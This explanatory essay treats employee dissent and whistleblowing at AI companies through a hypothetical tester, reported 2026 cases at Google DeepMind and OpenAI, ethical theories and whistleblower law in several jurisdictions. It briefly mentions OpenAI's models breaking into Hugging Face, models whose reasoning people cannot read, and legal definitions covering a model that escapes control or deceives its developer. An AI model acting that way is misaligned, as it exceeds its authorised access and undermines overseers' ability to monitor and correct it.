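Silence can contribute to a wrong when other people rely on it. If the company expects its testers to report problems before a launch, executives will take Ruth's silence to mean she has none to report. Colleagues who share her worry may think they are alone and keep quiet too. Nobody would conclude anything from Colin's silence, because nobody expects the receptionist to comment on testing.

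Thomas Aquinas drew a similar distinction in the thirteenth century. He listed silence among nine ways of sharing in someone else's theft in the *Summa Theologiae*, but he thought a person who fails to rebuke or resist a thief owes the victim compensation only if their position required them to act. Ruth's job is to find dangers and report them, so her silence counts against her on this test. An engineer on another team has a weaker duty, though Stanbury and colleagues would still give him some responsibility to act if he knew about the problem.

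Suppose Ruth objects and is overruled. If she then runs the shorter tests, she contributes as much to the launch as if she had kept quiet, but her contribution is easier to defend. Lepora and Goodin judge people by what they could expect at the time, so an objection with a 5 per cent chance of restoring the tests counts in her favour even though it failed. Repeated objections earn her less credit as the refusals add up, because a seventh memo to executives who ignored the first six has almost no chance of success. Having objected, she also can't later claim that she didn't know about the danger.

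### The threat behind an objection

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more willing to spend time fixing things. Hirschman argued that voice works better when backed by a threat of exit, because managers then have more reason to listen. But if leaving is very easy, the people who care most tend to leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

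Whether a company should give in to a threat of resignation can depend on who makes it. Using invented numbers, suppose that giving in to a demand would cost a company $50 million. A hundred engineers sign a petition. Each would cost $1 million to replace and has a 10 per cent chance of resigning if the company refuses, so refusing costs $10 million on average, which is less than giving in. If the chief scientist makes the same demand, also with a 10 per cent chance of leaving, and losing her would cost $1 billion, refusing costs $100 million on average and the company should give in.

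An engineer who defends her work by saying that someone else would do it can't easily also claim that she stays because of her influence. If a good replacement is waiting, her threat to leave puts little pressure on the company. She might still persuade managers with a good argument, since they sometimes just don't know about a problem.

Hirschman also described two traps for people who stay. If an organisation harms the public, a person who leaves will still suffer the harm, so she may feel that she must stay to prevent the worst, and feel it more strongly as the organisation's behaviour deteriorates. This trap applies readily to AI developers, because an employee who quits is still exposed to the risks her company creates. Officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside President Johnson's administration fell into the second trap. Their colleagues treated them as official dissenters,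 which made their objections predictable and easy to discount, and let everyone feel that the president had heard both sides.

### From a private word to a public letter

The easiest way to object is to raise a concern with a manager. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company's leaders agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, worried that METR wouldn't get enough access and said so internally. One vice president wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation. This was a modest success, and OpenAI was already under public scrutiny at the time.

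Jan Leike achieved less by disagreeing privately. When he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he said he had been at odds with its leaders over the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024). A private objection leaves little record, so leaders can forget it or take it less seriously than the employee intended.

Written dissent is harder to forget. Mikita Balesni, another OpenAI researcher, worried that people would lose the ability to read a model's written reasoning, known as its "chain of thought". In August 2026 he and some colleagues proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see. He shared the proposal inside OpenAI and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. The company's research leaders later agreed that keeping models' reasoning readable would take a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, though their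 agreement was not itself a commitment.

A petition shows managers how many people agree with an objection and who they are. In 2018 roughly 4,000 Google employees signed one against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

A public letter is even riskier for the people who sign it, because it can embarrass their employer and they can't take it back. "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter, reduced that risk by collecting more than 1,300 signatures from employees of several leading developers. One signer was Jasmine Wang, who worked on alignment at OpenAI. The signers wanted both an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up and tools for slowing automated AI research.

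By mid-September, Amodei and Altman had both said that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Their statements can't be credited to the letter alone, because they also followed METR's report on the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, and Amodei gave the attack as one of his reasons. The letter may have supplied the phrase, and it showed both men that many of their staff would support a slowdown. Agreeing with it also required little of them at the time, because it mainly called for international action. That action has not followed, and President Trump has dismissed the need for any slowdown, as NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* notes.

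### Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, tried nearly every form of internal objection in the first half of 2026. Turner's (2026) *Why I left Google DeepMind* is his own account, and he warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations.

Turner began objecting after federal officers shot two people dead in January. Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved, and he wanted it to stop. Google had already ignored a large petition about this, and he doubted it would care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. He thought a few people it couldn't easily replace might have more effect, which is Hirschman's point about exit. So he wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who suggested that he email the heads of Google, DeepMind and Google Cloud. None of them replied.

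In late February, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of its models, without the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner feared that Google would accept the same terms. He posted a message in an internal channel urging colleagues to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 people reacted with a heart. He then contacted them privately about a petition asking Dean to oppose such a deal, and about 250 people signed it within a day or two. In March, at Turner's request, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

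Turner also looked for help outside Google. At a conference in Paris, the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed to poll the members of his organisation on a statement supporting Anthropic's right to refuse. The poll never took place. According to Turner, the organisation's director said it needed more time, was unsure which principle to cite, and later saw no need because Anthropic had made its own statement.

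Turner's most substantial effort was a 25-page counter-proposal with contract terms that Google could offer the Pentagon. It included a review body that Turner suggested Dean lead, according to turntrout's *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a shorter version of Turner's essay. Experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff gave it a first review, and Turner heard nothing more.

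Google signed its own contract at the end of April. Senior managers had repeatedly told staff that it wouldn't, as Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports, and they didn't announce the contract. Turner found out late at night from a group chat. Under the contract, the Pentagon "should not" use Google's models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock pointed out that "should not" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Turner left on 9 June and published his account on 15 July.

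A Google spokesperson said the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. Google also said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replied that these commitments aren't binding, and the wording of the contract supports him.

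The campaign had less support than the one in 2018. A separate petition against classified work, addressed to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gathered about 600 signatures from a workforce of nearly 195,000, or 0.3 per cent. Nearly 5 per cent of a much smaller workforce had signed the Maven petition. Refusing the Pentagon had also become more dangerous, because the government had just punished Anthropic for doing so.

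Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign. Turner would have expected such a threat to win at least some binding terms, so he guesses that Dean never made one. This assumes the threat would have worked. If giving in to the chief scientist in the earlier example would cost the company $2 billion, it should refuse even if she is certain to leave. Dean did leave in August to found a start-up, though there is no public sign that the contract was the reason. Pichai held several meetings to try to keep him and his colleagues, which suggests Dean had leverage, but Google still let him go. Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman at the same time (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

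In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concludes that a "seat at the table" doesn't work. He asks when ethically minded executives would succeed if they couldn't get even one binding provision in a case this clear. That is a fair challenge to anyone at Google who claims to be steering the company on military work. Their failure is weaker evidence about other requests, such as a tester asking for two more weeks before a launch, because the company could agree to those without defying the Pentagon.

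His argument about pledges is stronger. In 2018 Dean and Hassabis both pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks someone who has signed such a pledge should explain how staying is consistent with it, explain why they no longer stand by it, or quit. If they stay and say nothing, people have less reason to believe future pledges.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang in simultaneous meetings. A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company began looking for the source of a leak.

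OpenAI's security team called several employees to meetings and asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped with METR's inquiry. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

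They say they were given different reasons. Korbak says he was told he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had discussed his proposal with Greenblatt, but says OpenAI had authorised the contact and he had removed company secrets first. Both say managers cited their disappearing messages.

Wang says she heard the reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. In her account in Financial Express, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and didn't act on her request to remove it. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. A company spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which makes it harder to see what Wang did wrong.

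The three wrote an open letter to OpenAI's board and its safety bodies. They urged the company to keep its models' reasoning visible and to honour its promise to let in outside evaluators. They also wrote that the dismissals had left their former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure which safety work the rules allowed.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter, but it gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" and said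 that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say what the further breach was, which information the company believes the three mishandled, or who spoke to The Information. It is also unclear what happened to the other employees the security team questioned. Their treatment would be the best test of OpenAI's denial. Retaliation against the three would look more likely if some of those employees had used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, and less likely if OpenAI also dismissed people who had done the same things but never campaigned on safety.

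Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings were at the same time. His suspicion is reasonable, but a leak inquiry can find different violations by different people, and a company might hold simultaneous meetings so that employees can't warn one another. Balesni has said he believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its short-term interests. He later said part of him hoped the explanation was just a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep.

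OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Both had worked on the team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal. The dismissals could be part of a pattern of punishing people who care about safety, or they could be the result of a strict secrecy rule, which would catch more safety researchers even if enforced fairly because they have more reason than most staff to talk to outsiders.

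The dismissals can silence other employees whatever OpenAI's motive was. Staff who don't know which rule the three broke will avoid anything that looks similar, and Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. The company could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on how staff may deal with outside evaluators, as Korbak has called for. It could do this without discussing anyone's employment.

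### Whether pressure from staff works

In November 2026, Wiblin argued that people who hold AI companies to account have a "pretty remarkable" record for the modest effort involved. He meant staff who object or resign, as well as journalists, experts and campaigners. He thinks many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies fear losing talent if employees decide they work for the bad guys.

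Several changes fit his claim, but the evidence that pressure caused them varies.

| Change | Pressure before it | Other possible causes | Evidence that pressure caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google gives up Project Maven, 2018 | Petition and resignations | The contract was small | Strong |
| OpenAI creates a safety committee, May 2024 | Leike's public resignation that month | It was starting to train a new model | Moderate |
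| OpenAI accepts 20 conditions on its restructuring, 2025 | Open letter from former staff and experts | Two attorneys general had the power to object | Moderate |
| Amodei and Altman call for a slower pace, September 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" and Coxon's resignation | The Hugging Face attack and faster AI progress | Weak for the letter |
| Anthropic promises to revise its draft bill, October 2026 | Public criticism after a leak | Few | Strong, but mostly from outsiders |

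OpenAI's safety committee was a small concession, because Altman was one of its four members. The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring were more substantial. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported that former employees and independent experts had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the restructuring. The attorneys general allowed it but secured 20 concessions, according to the campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026), who think the most important is the rule that directors must put the mission first in safety decisions. The former staff contributed arguments and inside knowledge, but they depended on officials with the power to block the restructuring.

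The table leaves out the failures. Google signed its Pentagon contract despite two petitions, and the contract was still in force in October, when another DeepMind engineer resigned over the company's military work (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Many private objections must also have failed without anyone outside hearing about them. Nobody has compiled a fair record, which would count every request.

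In most of the successes, the company gave up something fairly minor, or somebody with legal power supported the critics. In none of them did employees stop a training run that their leaders wanted. Wiblin's claim is therefore plausible for modest changes, but it is a poor reason to expect objections to halt a dangerous project.

An objection can be worth making even when it is unlikely to succeed. On the earlier figures, a memo with a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting the company's added risk by a tenth would save 800 lives in expectation, and it might take Ruth an afternoon to write. But she can count that benefit only if the chance is real, so she needs to notice when nobody is listening any more.

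### Signs that objecting isn't working

Leaders can hear a concern without ever deciding what to do about it. Turner's proposal reached the right people and received a first review, and nobody had rejected it when Google signed a contract without its terms. Ruth can make it harder for leaders to put off a decision by asking who will decide about the shorter tests and requesting an answer by a specific date before the launch. A refusal with reasons is more useful to her than months of sympathy, because she can answer the reasons or stop waiting.

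Self-censorship is harder to notice because the people who keep quiet leave no record. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that a set of interviews about extinction risk featured more former employees of AI companies than current ones. He mainly blames cultural pressure, and sometimes a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks did speak publicly, but both hold senior positions, and a new recruit may feel less secure. Ruth could compare the first draft of her memo with the version she sends. If she keeps removing the sentence about how bad the danger is, executives aren't getting her real view.

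Fear also makes outside checks less useful. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees sometimes tell independent reviewers about problems they haven't shared with management, but self-censorship can limit this. Wang worries that OpenAI's remaining staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on. If Ruth's colleagues rehearse harmless answers before an evaluator arrives, she learns very little from a clean report.

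Retaliation can be harder to notice than dismissal. A manager might stop inviting Ruth to launch meetings, move her to a minor project or give her a poor review for being difficult. Any of these can have an innocent explanation, so she should compare her treatment with that of colleagues who do similar work but haven't objected. She should keep a dated record of what she raised and what followed, but without copying confidential documents. The law protects only some disclosures, and mishandling information would give the company a separate reason to dismiss her. If two deadlines for a decision pass without an answer, she should treat that as a refusal and stop seeing another memo as a reason to stay.

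## When to blow the whistle, and what protects those who do

Suppose one of Ruth's tests shows that a new model can guide someone with little training through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. She repeats the test twice and gets the same result. Her manager thinks the test was badly designed and tells her to leave it out of the risk report. Executives will use that report to approve the launch, and the company will publish a summary of it. Ruth has argued with him, but he hasn't changed his mind.

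An employee could blow the whistle, which means disclosing danger or wrongdoing to someone outside her normal chain of command who can act on it. That might be a regulator, a journalist or a director of her own company. Philosophers disagree about when she may do this and when she must.

### De George on preventing harm

In the early 1980s, the business ethicist Richard De George gave the most widely taught answer to the question of when to blow the whistle. He was writing partly about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. He thought other writers were placing too much moral responsibility on engineers, and he doubted that Ford's engineers had been obliged to go public.

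On his account, an employee may go outside the company if its product or policy will do serious harm to the public, she has told her immediate superior, and she has then exhausted the internal channels, up to the board if necessary. She *must* do so only if she also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to believe that going public will lead to the necessary changes, with a chance of success that is worth the risk to herself.

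Ruth has told her manager but not the board, so De George would not yet permit her to go to a regulator. If the board refuses to act, she may go, but she has a duty to do so only if somebody outside is likely to fix the problem. De George therefore asks least of employees where no regulator has the power to intervene, which may be where an insider's warning is most needed.

His last condition is also awkward when a disclosure has a tiny chance of preventing an enormous harm. Suppose going public has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people:

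`0.001 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1 life saved in expectation`

Many people would risk a career to save a life, but on De George's account Ruth has no duty to make her disclosure, because she could hardly claim good reason to believe it will work.

### Davis on complicity

Michael Davis, a philosopher of engineering ethics, argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this account fits few real whistleblowers. It treats them as bystanders who can prevent harm without undue hardship, when most suffer badly and prevent very little. His main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly told a presidential commission what he knew only after the seven astronauts had died.

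Davis thinks the duty to blow the whistle comes from the employee's own part in the wrong. An employee must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work, belongs to the organisation voluntarily, and believes that it is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks out. Those beliefs have to be justified and true. She doesn't have to expect success, because the reason for speaking out is to stop taking part in the wrong.

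This fits Ruth's case well, since the misleading report would be her own work. She would have a duty to speak even if no regulator was likely to listen. If telling a director got the result back into the report, her work would no longer contribute to the deception and she wouldn't have to go further.

The theory works less well for people who know about a wrong but have no part in it. Suppose Omar, who maintains the testing servers, happens to see the result and the manager's instruction. He knows as much as Ruth, but his work contributes almost nothing to the report, so under the theory he has little or no duty to reveal it. Ruth might also escape the duty by getting a colleague to write the report, which seems too easy.

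### Ceva and Bocchiola on the duties of a job

The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola would include Omar. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018), they start from the idea that people in an organisation hold their powers for a purpose and owe one another an account of how they use them. A manager has authority over a risk report so that it will be accurate and useful. If he uses that authority to hide a result, colleagues who know have a duty to report him so that the organisation can correct itself. This duty is part of the job, like keeping honest accounts, and the organisation owes its staff a safe way to carry it out.

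On this view, it matters less whether the model is dangerous. Even if the manager is right that the test was flawed, he should have included the result and explained his doubts.

The account fits public bodies most easily, because citizens can say what a ministry's powers are for. A manager at an ordinary company could argue that he serves its purpose by protecting a profitable launch. That argument is weaker at OpenAI or Anthropic, which have written public purposes into their legal structures. The account faces a more serious difficulty if the whole company discusses Ruth's result openly, follows its procedures and decides to launch anyway. Everyone has then used their powers as intended, so there may be no misuse to report, even if the decision is reckless.

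| Change to the case | De George | Davis | Ceva and Bocchiola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth hasn't told the board yet | She may not go outside | She needn't go outside if the board would restore the result | She must report, normally starting inside |
| The board refuses, and no regulator can act | She may go outside but needn't | She must | She must keep trying to have someone hold the manager to account |
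| Omar sees the instruction by chance | The same conditions apply to him | He has little or no duty | He must report it |
| The test was flawed, but the manager still hid it | No serious harm, so a weak case | She must if hiding it was a serious wrong | She must report it |
| The company openly accepts the danger | She may go outside, and perhaps must | She must if launching is a serious wrong | There may be nothing to report |

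Davis seems right about Ruth's own duty, because she would be writing the report that deceives people. But De George's conditions are still good advice on how to carry it out. A whistleblower who has checked her evidence, taken her concerns to the board and found somebody able to act is more likely to achieve something and less likely to harm an innocent manager.

### Why AI makes this harder

A company that trains a dangerous model may not be breaking any law. Most whistleblower statutes were written to address fraud, pollution and faulty products, where an employee can point to a rule her employer broke. Hubinger's complaint that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence could be correct without describing a violation.

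The evidence is also uncertain. Suppose Ruth's test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models but also 10 per cent of safe ones, and one model in 20 is dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 safe ones, so a model that fails has about a 32 per cent chance of being dangerous:

`45 ÷ (45 + 95) ≈ 0.32`

Repeating the test may not help, because a badly designed test can give the same wrong result three times. A 32 per cent chance that a model can help make a biological weapon is an excellent reason to delay the launch, but it wouldn't convince De George's impartial observer that the danger is real. Ruth can be much surer that her manager told her to hide the result.

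Some of what Ruth knows could also do harm if revealed. A full account of her test might teach someone how to get the model's help with a virus, and details of a new training method could help a less careful rival catch up. She can usually avoid this by disclosing that a serious result exists, who has it and who hid it, while leaving out the method. That works better with a regulator who can demand the full record than with a newspaper, whose readers have to take her word for it.

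Keeping everything secret also has drawbacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, found that AI companies were systematically opaque in key areas. It recommended whistleblower protection as one of the main remedies.

Sonia Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* likewise proposes whistleblowing to counter trade secrecy. She describes Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. He risked liability for breaking his non-disclosure agreements, and his account led to a series of federal inquiries.

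### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks they worried about weren't yet regulated. The letter followed an outcry over OpenAI's exit agreements, which had restricted criticism by former staff.

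They asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away someone's shares for such criticism. It would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

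The last principle is the most controversial, because an employee would decide for herself that the other processes had failed. The signatories tried to limit that risk by accepting that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline. But a company hotline doesn't reach regulators or an independent body, so it met only part of the request.

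California has since written some of this into law, requiring the biggest developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and barring them from using contracts to block certain reports to the government. No American state has put the fourth principle into its AI legislation.

### California

Legal protection for these disclosures differs greatly from place to place, and small details of a person's job, contract or location can change whether they are protected. The rest of this section describes the law as of December 2026 and is not legal advice.

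SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text the California Legislature passed gives its special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes Ruth but not Colin the receptionist.

Many people are neither clearly covered by the definition nor clearly excluded from it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could read it broadly enough to include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or narrowly enough to include only the team that handles catastrophic risks.

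A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk", even if the company is acting lawfully. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

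Ruth's virus result could qualify. The Institute notes that a model that helps a human criminal carry out a huge cyberattack would not. A model likely to kill 49 people wouldn't qualify either. The act also sets no percentage for a "material" risk, so an employee who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent can't be sure it counts.

The manager's instruction gives Ruth simpler grounds for a report. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe she is reporting a violation. Omar could report the misleading summary too, even if he isn't a covered employee and couldn't safely report the danger by itself. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators added an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith,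 so the company might argue that the manager honestly doubted the test. Ruth and Omar would still be protected if their suspicion was reasonable.

Whistleblowers have to choose the right recipient. For covered employees, SB 53 lists the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside safety researchers. OpenAI's October dismissals involved contact with such researchers.

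If the company punishes Ruth for a protected report, she can sue. She would have to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order the company not to punish her while the case continues, and can make it pay her legal fees if she wins.

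However, the state's own penalty for retaliation is a smaller threat to the company than Ruth's lawsuit. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum fine at $10,000. A "large" developer under the act has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine would be less than 0.002 per cent of its revenue.

The act doesn't cover contractors, though companies often hire them to test models. Legislators removed them from an earlier version. It also doesn't cover harm from lawful federal activity, so a Google engineer who objects to what the Pentagon lawfully does with a model can't use its catastrophic-risk protection. A protected warning may also achieve little. According to the Institute, the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a company endangers people lawfully. The launch could go ahead even if Ruth is safe from retaliation.

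### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects far more people than SB 53. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff, and also colleagues and relatives who might suffer for helping them. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. That law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so hiding a serious test result could well be a breach.

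A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. She can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has run a secure reporting channel since November 2025. If her employer then treats her badly, it has to prove that it had another reason for doing so. She is not liable for revealing a trade secret if she reasonably believed that she had to reveal it to expose the breach.

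The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. She can go public if she has reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can do so immediately if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach. These rules are close to the fourth principle of the 2024 letter.

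However, she must be reporting a breach of EU law, or at least conduct that defeats the purpose of its rules. Reporting a danger that the AI Act permits isn't enough. The member states' own laws provide the protection, so an engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report but probably couldn't rely on a European court to save her job. Google DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU too, but British law protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows a likely danger to someone's health or safety. That test may suit some AI risks better than the EU's.

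### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act adds no protections for employees who blow the whistle. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* reported that an earlier draft would have let whistleblowers ask a court for an injunction. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final version omits the draft's whistleblower protections.

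The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* provides for a system that lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident. Ruth could use it, but nothing in the act would stop her company from dismissing her for doing so. Her result wouldn't count as an incident anyway, because under the act an incident generally involves actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception.

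She would still have New York's general whistleblower law, which is better than California's in some ways and doesn't require her to predict 50 deaths. Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021) explains that the law protects an employee who reasonably believes that conduct is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

New York's whistleblower law also covers independent contractors and former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Expands Whistleblower Law to Shield Contractors* (2021). Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists a jury trial, payment for lost future earnings, punitive damages and a $10,000 civil penalty among the remedies. A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore have better protection than one in San Francisco, even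 though only California included whistleblower protections in its AI law.

Illinois copied California's wording but left out much of the enforcement. The whistleblower duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also begin on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act protects the same kind of covered employee and adds the state's emergency management agency to the recipients of reports. But it has none of California's rules on the burden of proof, injunctions or legal fees. It creates no private right to sue, and it doesn't list retaliation among the violations that carry a fine.

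An employee in Illinois would therefore probably have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act. SB 315 amends that act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Since 2025, the act has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, which should help an employee who reports a risk that breaks no law.

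Illinois's SB 315 also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from freedom-of-information requests, but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. Anyone who needs a report to stay confidential should ask a lawyer about this before sending it.

Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states' laws are similar enough to set a de facto national standard for developers, but the laws differ much more in how they treat employees.

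| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Protected recipients | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Staff responsible for serious AI risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | Attorney general, federal authority, superior, or covered colleague able to act | Lawsuit, injunction, legal fees |
| California's general law | All employees | A suspected breach of any law | Government agency, superior, or colleague able to act | Lawsuit, and a fine of up to $10,000 |
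| EU directive with the AI Act | Staff, contractors, former staff, applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act | Company or authority, and the public in some cases | National remedies, with the burden of proof on the employer |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody specifically | Nothing specific | None | None |
| New York's general law | Employees, former employees, contractors | Illegality, or a substantial and specific danger | Supervisor or public body | Lawsuit with a jury, damages, $10,000 penalty |
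| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus the emergency management agency | None of its own, so she would need the general Whistleblower Act |

### Federal law

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and members of the House introduced a matching bill. The legislation would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations, let them take complaints to the Labor Department and then to court, and stop companies from making them sign those rights away. It appears not to have left committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

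Some older federal laws protect employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. Google and Meta are listed, and so is Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November. If one of these companies told investors that a model had passed every serious safety test, and an employee knew that it hadn't, she might have a case to take to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

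Federal trade secrets law also gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity would cover Ruth's report of a misleading safety summary better than it would cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined how whistleblowing had harmed people in other industries. They randomly sampled 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri typically spent between 90 minutes and three hours researching a case, using interviews and news reports,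 and recorded answers to 58 questions about each one.

More than 90 per cent of the whistleblowers were insiders. Half of them first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually went to someone outside it. Only four people, or 13 per cent, sought anonymity, and two of them later had their identities exposed.

| Outcome | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Some form of retaliation | 57–67% |
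| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
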